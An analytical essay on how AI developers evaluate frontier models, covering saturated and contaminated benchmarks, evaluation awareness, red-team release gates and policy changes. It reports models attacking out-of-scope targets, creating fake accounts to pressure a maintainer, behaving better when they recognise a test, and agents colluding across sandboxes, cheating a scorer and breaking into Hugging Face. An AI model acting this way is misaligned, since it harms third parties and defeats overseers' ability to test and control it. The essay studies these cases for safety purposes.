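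METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made two criticisms of Anthropic's argument, as presented in a separate risk report, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. The second criticism is more serious because, if ten researchers with a model could do the work of 30, all 16 respondents could correctly answer that the model can't replace a researcher, even though the danger the threshold is meant to catch might be growing.

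Still, the survey had some value. People who work with a model every day see it lose track of a week-long project, which an automated test lasting a few hours can't show. Anthropic had also made the decision depend less on the survey's answer. After Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard that would apply if the model had crossed the research threshold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

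When a test is inconclusive, it is sensible to act as if the result were bad, provided the precautions are practical. Anthropic found the safeguards for its lower danger level practical but warned that those planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. An inconclusive test is a much bigger problem if the company can't put the necessary safeguards in place.

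Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't think this had posed a significant risk, since it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but that finding came partly from the same testing process.

### From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.2

Later system cards relied heavily on comparisons between models. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model was no more advanced overall than the earlier Mythos Preview. In July 2026, Anthropic used similar reasoning in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. It judged that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already found to pose very low alignment risk (risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions).

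Comparing a new model with one already accepted can save a lot of testing. If a company has good reason to accept a model, it has good reason to accept a weaker one with the same tendencies. But the new model has to be weaker in every way that matters, and Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the biology evaluations, including one on evading the screening of DNA orders. The comparison also needs tests on which the stronger model scores below the maximum, because if both models score 100%, nobody can tell which is more capable.

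The chain of comparisons has to begin with a model that someone assessed directly, and any mistake in that assessment carries over to every model that Anthropic compares with it. Mythos 5, released in June, was assessed directly, since Anthropic called it the most capable model it had ever trained. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has extra safeguards so that anyone can use it, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

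In September, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range the company associates with a danger threshold for harmful manipulation. The test measured how well the model could run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated, so even a score in that range was hard to interpret.

Outside reviewers had little independent evidence about Mythos 5.1's research abilities. METR (2026) relied primarily on material from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, together with background from its own earlier work. It had ten business days of access to run a few tests itself. If most of the benchmarks are near their ceiling or share blind spots, a reviewer learns little more from 212 scores than from 20.

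By then Anthropic had begun to report a measure closer to the harm itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, says that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Measuring pace addresses METR's complaint about partial automation, and it has no maximum score. But a company can measure the acceleration only after its researchers have been using the model, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to give them access.

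The newest card, for Mythos 5.2, appeared in November and describes an exercise in which teams of specialists used the model on difficult scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz, who reviews most of these cards, agreed that the model hadn't crossed the next biology threshold but asked what number would have shown that it had. Without that number, each model can look like a modest step from the one before, even as the steps add up to a change that nobody would have accepted all at once.

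Mowshowitz disagreed with the verdict on research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold is 2, that estimate doesn't establish whether the company has crossed it. In its earlier review of the model itself, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

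### How OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Software engineering is one of the abilities OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. For 18 months, one of OpenAI's main measures of this ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The benchmark shaped what people believed about how fast models were improving, though no particular score decided whether OpenAI could release a model.

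The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. Many of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 published 500 that passed.

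By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

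In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and rejected repairs that worked. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault and still fail for choosing another name. In 26, the tests were too wide. The programmers behind one repair had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. The other seven had other flaws.

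The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model kept failing. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. If the other problems were all sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best model was already within three points of that, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure progress.

Some models also solved problems that they shouldn't have been able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points of the total score. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the problem description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting, which suggests that the model's training data covered the change.

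To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or details of the problem's exact wording, for at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

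Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable. Underestimating the model is the more dangerous error for a safety decision. Anthropic's autonomy tests for Opus 4.6 included a hard subset of the benchmark. If the unfair problems are concentrated among the hard ones, a model could fail much of that subset despite having the skill the test was meant to rule out.

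The benchmark could also miss real progress. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, but on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, they scored 37.6% and 68.8%.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests were ready. It found signs that models had trained on SWE-bench Pro's answers too, but these were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Any benchmark made from public code is likely to leak into training data eventually. OpenAI is also investing in private tests written by experts, which should last longer. But outsiders can't inspect a private test, and they could show what was wrong with SWE-bench Verified partly because it was public.

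### When a model recognises the test

A test of what a model tends to do has to show how the model would behave in ordinary use. That becomes difficult if the model can recognise that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness, and harder test problems won't fix this. Volkswagen's cars could also detect emissions tests and change their behaviour, but engineers had to write software for that, whereas a language model can learn to do it without anyone intending it.

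The best-documented case began with a serious accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

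Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run without a live internet connection. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue. They also asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after 16 it attacked in every run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

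They then ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to a forbidden target | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
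| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but GPT-5.5's reasoning shows that it held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past those obstacles. GPT-5.5's record is therefore evidence of what it could do, but only weak evidence of whether it would respect a limit.

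The newer Claude models look much better, but they also recognised the test much more often. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explains it.

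Suppose that Mythos 5.1 had the same tendencies as Mythos 5 and held back from attacking only when it recognised a test. Attacks fell from 60% of runs to 0.3%, so recognition would have had to prevent 199 of every 200 attacks. That is possible, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. But unless Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in almost every run, some of the improvement was real.

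If a model's recognition that it is being tested prevents a share *w* of the bad behaviour that would otherwise occur, the true rate is the measured rate divided by (1 − *w*). A measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2% if *w* is one half and 10% if *w* is nine tenths. Developers therefore need to know *w*, but they rarely publish an estimate.

A blogger's quick experiment gives a rough estimate of *w*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that made cheating easy and sometimes told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs when told this and 34% when not. On those numbers *w* is about 0.8, so a test that the model recognised would understate its cheating almost fivefold. Telling Fable 5.1 made little difference: it cheated in 53% of runs when told and 57% when not.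 The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic measures how often its models recognise a test. Its system card for Mythos 5.2 reported signs that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But the card contains little or nothing on how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An average can also hide where the problem is worst. Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says the share was highest in situations such as a threatened shutdown, where good behaviour matters most.

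A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it might attack a target it takes to be imaginary but leave a real one alone. GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of its runs. This doesn't fully excuse bad behaviour, because in the July incident Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called the situation a simulation. Recognition of the test therefore weakens the evidence from a bad result somewhat, but it makes a good result much less reassuring.

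Developers can try to make tests more realistic. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. Newer models may be able to tell the difference. When UK AISI later asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish tests from real use, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

Another approach is to suppress a model's internal signs of recognizing that it is being tested and see what changes. When Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.8, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and deceived people somewhat more often. But in one case, suppressing a meaningless internal pattern as a control reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much, so some of the change may have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its awareness.

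The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and handling incidents well. Real use can't mislead developers in quite the way tests can, but by then the system can cause actual harm. Developers also need evidence to justify the first stage of a gradual release, so tests before release still matter, particularly when they find a problem.

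### What a saturated test can still do

Whether a test is saturated depends on which models take it. A test that is too easy for Opus 4.6 may still be hard for a small, cheap model, and most weaker models may still score low enough to rule out danger. A developer with a dozen small models can clear most of them with the test and reserve expensive trials with human experts for the rest.

Old tests can also reveal that something has got worse. The Opus 4.8 card includes a standard test of social bias on which the model's bias scores were close to zero, so there was little left to learn about bias from it. But across recent versions, accuracy on the questions that had a clear answer fell from 88% to 81% and then 72%. When Opus 4.8 got one of these wrong, it almost always answered that the matter couldn't be determined, even when the text stated the answer plainly. A drop like that could come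 from overcautious training, a fault in the testing software or a model deliberately doing badly, all of which are worth investigating before release.

A test can still be used to compare models over time as long as their scores differ. The influence campaign test appeared saturated for Mythos 5.1 and no longer gave a clear result about the danger threshold, but a few weeks later it still ranked Opus 5.5 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A developer that introduces a harder test should run both tests on the same few models to link the old scores to the new ones. Meta's figures for violent posts became hard to compare over time because the company changed how its reviewers labelled posts.

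SWE-bench Verified is less suitable for this because later models may have seen more of its answers in training, so rising scores could reflect memorization as much as skill.

When Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.6, it left out the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated. Nobody could mistake scores from those tests for evidence of safety, but Anthropic also lost an easy way to notice an unexpected drop in performance. It could have kept running the automated tests and reported the results separately, with a note that they played no part in the release decision.

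## Should a red-team gate that misses most failures still block a release?

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The exercise is a gate if a company won't release an AI model until the team has finished and someone has dealt with what it found. Red teams probably miss most of a model's weaknesses, because users can type anything and the team has limited time. The gate should still be able to block a release, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whereas a failed polygraph doesn't prove that anyone is a spy. A clean result proves much less, so it is a weak reason to release a model.

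### From scope to sign-off

A red team first decides what it will attack and what would count as a failure. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) listed questions for this stage: which version of the model the team will test, which safeguards are already running, which harms matter, and how much risk is acceptable. The last question is the most important for a gate, because if nobody writes down beforehand what would stop the release, the people who want to release the model will decide that after they have seen the findings.

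Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from public reports and found that three kinds of team carried out the attacks: handpicked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and other language models. The crowds had limited time, so they concentrated on harms that were easy to produce and may have left harder ones untested. The experts had more time and sometimes got a version of the model without its safeguards.

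The red team then reports its findings, and somebody fixes the problems. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). This keeps the red team from judging its own fixes, but a product team must weigh each fix against everything else it has to do before launch.

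The red team should test again after the fixes. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want organisations to track every finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They consider red teaming without these steps "performative". The team needs to try new attacks as well as the original one, because the developer may have blocked one route to a weakness and left others open.

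Finally, someone has to approve the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the final judgment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. At both companies, executives who can stop a release also have to worry about revenue.

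### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from ordinary use and the model handles all of them safely. If the model failed on 1% of such prompts, it would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n*.

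| Clean random trials | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

That is useful for accidents, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, but much less useful for attackers, who don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one in a million ordinary prompts gets past the safeguards. A run of 300 random trials would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day, succeed every time, and pass it on to others.

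Red teams choose their inputs, as attackers do, so 300 failed attempts by skilled people are better evidence than 300 random prompts. But those failures show only that this team's chance of success per attempt is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true chance is just under 1%, another equally skilled attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

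The attempts must also be independent. If the 300 consist of 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the team has run only ten independent trials. Ten clean trials rule out only success rates above 26%. Feffer and colleagues found a case in which testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because it gave easy results.

A company can estimate what its red team misses by hiring a second team to work independently, much as biologists estimate fish populations from two separate catches. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses, the second finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's weaknesses, so it probably found about a third of all of them, which puts the total near 60. The two teams together found 30, so about 30 remain. With red teams, this estimate is likely to be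 too low, because both teams will find the obvious weaknesses, which inflates the overlap.

### Why a finding should still block

Suppose that one model in five has a weakness serious enough to stop its release, and that the red team finds such a weakness 30% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of a serious weakness from 20% to 15%. A finding raises it to nearly 100%, because the team has made the model fail and can demonstrate how. Out of 100 models, the gate correctly stops six and lets 14 bad ones through. By contrast, in the National Research Council's polygraph example, fewer than one flag in 200 was correct.

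The false alarm rate isn't quite zero, because a red team can produce a failure that would never hurt anyone. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model might help someone write fiction or summarise patients' medical records, and the second use is much riskier. A gate that blocked on every finding would probably block every release, because the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete", according to one of their eight lessons. The company has to decide, preferably during scoping, how severe a finding must be to block a release.

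The gate also delays harmless models. If the attack period adds two weeks to each of the 100 releases, finding six serious weaknesses takes 200 weeks of delay, or about 33 weeks each. That much delay would be unreasonable for catching rude jokes, which a company can fix after release. It might be worthwhile for a weakness that lets a model help someone build a biological weapon, because no later fix can undo that help. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall those either. So the case for blocking a release depends more on whether the company could undo the harm than on how many weaknesses the team misses.

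### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as a solution to every risk would "verge on security theater", Schneier's phrase for much of airport security. When they wrote, governments and companies were presenting red-teaming as an answer to almost any worry about AI. An American executive order had mentioned it eight times, but its definition didn't specify who should attack what or what should happen to the findings.

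Feffer and colleagues' evidence was mostly about how vague red-teaming was. The six exercises had different goals, and many looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Only three led to published examples of specific failures. One of those three released all 38,961 of its attacks so that others could test their own models, but there was no standard for what companies should disclose. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might do better work in private and didn't argue that red-teaming was useless. The cases involved models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the paper is now mainly a record of what companies were willing to show in 2023.

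Microsoft's experience is a partial answer. By October 2024 its red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and they cite research showing that real attackers prefer simple techniques. A red team without rare skills can therefore find many of the weaknesses that ordinary criminals would use. The team also learned to attack the whole product, because testing the model alone would miss weaknesses in the software around it. It could also look for kinds of harm that had no benchmark yet.

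None of this shows how much the team missed. A red team's own records are a poor source for that, because the team seldom learns about its misses, just as polygraph examiners seldom hear about the guilty people they passed.

Two developments in 2026 help a little. Anthropic had long run what it calls a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company built an automated red team and compared it with bounties on its biological safeguards that ran from April to September. The company declared the goal met in October, nearly three months early.

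If that is right, machines can now search for some weaknesses at least as well as a large crowd of people. But the company judged its own success, and it compared the two searches only with each other. It didn't compare them with the number of weaknesses that exist, so both could have missed the same one.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a limited number of staff using a model trained for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. In one example, each step the model took could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result of the whole sequence. OpenAI paused internal use and turned the incidents into new tests. A red team that attacks a model for an afternoon at a time would probably have missed these failures too, because they take longer to develop.

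### A deadline, a record and someone to blame

A gate can improve safety even when the red team finds nothing, because engineers know it is coming. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 post that its scaling policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". It gave the example of its classifiers, which scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic improved them to comply with its own standard for chemical and biological risks. It had hoped from the start that requiring safeguards before launch would show its growing workforce that they mattered.

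This is a company's opinion of its own policy, and nobody knows what the company would have built without one. The opinion is still fairly believable, partly because the same post lists several ways the policy had failed.

A weakness that engineers fix in advance never appears in the red team's report. A short list of findings can therefore mean that the gate is working well or that the red team is bad at its job. Engineers can tell the difference by leaving some known weaknesses in a test copy of the model and counting how many the team finds, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images.

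A deadline may not work as well if the gate can't block a release, especially when a fix would delay the launch. A product manager who knows that the launch date won't move has little reason to give up two engineers for a month. Anthropic did meet a red-teaming goal before its public target date with no penalty for missing it, but the company had chosen that goal itself, and the work didn't hold up a product.

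A written rule also creates a useful record. In 2024 Anthropic published a list of times it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders could recognise them as lapses only because the policy was written down. The list also shows that Anthropic responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse. That may well be true, but people should be able to see such changes.

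Sign-off makes an executive accountable for the release, since someone who has read the findings and approved it can't later claim not to have known. That helps only if the findings reach the executive in a clear form and someone outside the company can eventually read them. Otherwise the signature may just reassure everyone else, including the staff who monitor the model after release, who may then monitor it less closely.

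### The Hugging Face break-in

A gate at release can't prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

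Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) communicated on an unauthorised message board, although each was supposed to be in a separate sandbox. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (METR, 2026).

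No release gate would have caught this, because nobody was proposing a release. Anthropic's old rules had a similar gap. The list of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that from October 2024, under its stricter standard, a model had to pass intensive red-teaming before the public could use it. For internal use and safety testing, the policy called for access controls and monitoring instead. This made sense while the main danger was a stranger misusing a chatbot, but less so when a model can attack other companies from inside the developer's network.

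OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the break-in to new work on monitoring and security. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. It introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" that Astra had to pass before more staff could use it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

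These reviews would help if a model misbehaved in research and the company was about to give it to hundreds of employees. They would not have prevented the July break-in, because those agents were still in a research evaluation and hadn't reached the first review. As described in the previous section, the model may also recognise when its intentions are being tested.

For that early stage, OpenAI has to rely on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop a model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. In July the agents were active for days, so a fast stop would have helped only if someone had noticed them early. Isolation also failed in September, a month after OpenAI announced its stronger safeguards, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation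 of its most capable models until 1 October.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's public withdrawal of part of a gate is a useful case. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before version 3, still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

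| | Before | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Don't train or deploy, subject to an escape clause | Must delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
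| Plans for future safeguards | Required standards, mostly undefined | Published goals that aren't binding |
| Public account of the risks | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

The policy requires Anthropic to delay in two narrow situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could greatly accelerate research and it clearly leads everyone else. The second is when all its competitors at that level can show that their models are safe and it can't yet match them. The policy doesn't require it to wait in the case Anthropic worries about most, where at least one careless rival is close behind.

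Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that its tests couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the American government had shown little interest in safety rules. As an example of a safeguard that no company could manage alone, the post cites security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report found was "currently not possible".

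In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund mention another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Any gate has this problem if failing it has serious consequences for the people who interpret the test.

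The timing of one change invites suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to fit two years of AI progress into one. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable, but the new policy only recommends that the industry do so. In the company's defence, it had already published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

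Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought a promise nobody will keep is worse than an honest statement of limits. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought the change was a smaller loss than other critics did. But they also thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. The new reports also still rely largely on Anthropic judging its own work.

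Critics complain that Anthropic made the promise look firmer than it was. The escape clause was in a footnote, and at first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore reserved the right to loosen its rules, and in that narrow sense it broke no promise. But many people took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic gained trust from a reading of its policy that it didn't intend to honour in all circumstances, and it has fairly lost some of that trust.

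On 30 November, nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had nonetheless paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for them. He wrote that it had also limited how staff could use one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both statements. Press reports disagree about what a further six-week delay applies to. Johnson reports a delay to the release of the latest model, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, report a delay to training.

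The release pause is an example of a gate working. Anthropic found that a safeguard fell short and held the models back, though no rule forced it to. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which slightly weakens the argument that no company can afford to stop alone. But a pause of weeks costs much less than a pause of a year. Anthropic also chose the standard its classifiers had to meet, and it can decide for itself when they have met it. In its current policy, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy's two rules don't cover.

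### What the state laws require

A company can rewrite its own policy, so it matters whether the law requires it to keep any part of a gate. Three American states now regulate developers of the most advanced models. The table's details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

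| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

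New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. A company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI would probably worry less about the fine than about the publicity.

None of these requirements specifies a test that a model must pass or how long a red team must attack it. A developer publishes its own approach to assessing and managing catastrophic risk. In May 2026, for instance, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its existing practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it didn't prevent the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document.

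Leaving out specific tests was probably wise. A law written in 2024 might have required biology quizzes that nearly every new model now passes, and companies would still have to run them. But a developer can also replace a demanding red-team exercise with an easy one if it publishes a framework describing the easy one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants federal legislation to go further and include testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Until something like that passes, the Illinois audits may come closest to an outside check. An auditor could at least find out whether a company ran the red-team exercise it had described and whether anyone fixed the problems the team found.

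## Why do institutions keep failing checks, and how can one be withdrawn safely?

A weak check can stay in place for years despite evidence that it works poorly, because the official who could remove it risks more by acting than by leaving it alone. That official gets the blame if an attack follows the removal, but nobody loses a job over the small daily burden the check places on passengers, employees or users. Fear of blame can also make a removal dangerous, because it gives an official who has scrapped a check good reason not to look for the damage.

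### Who gets blamed

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood described how officials protect themselves by arguing that nothing went wrong, passing responsibility to another body, or sticking to procedures that are hard to criticise. Running the standard check is one such procedure. If a bomb is missed, an official who followed the rules by running the check is harder to blame than one who chose to drop it.

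An official who removes a weak check can risk far more blame than the added danger justifies. Suppose that without a certain check attackers would succeed once every 20 years on average, and that the check would stop 5% of those attacks. An official who removes it and stays in the job for four years has about an 18% chance of seeing a successful attack in that time. Keeping the check would have lowered the chance to about 17%. But people will probably blame the removal for any attack that follows it, even though it raised the chance of one by less than a percentage point.

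The benefits of a check are also hard to see. In his interview with Rahmanan, the aviation professor Jeffrey Price asked, "How often does an attack not take place because of screening measures?" The question is fair, but people can use it to defend useless checks as well as useful ones, because nobody can count the attacks a check has prevented.

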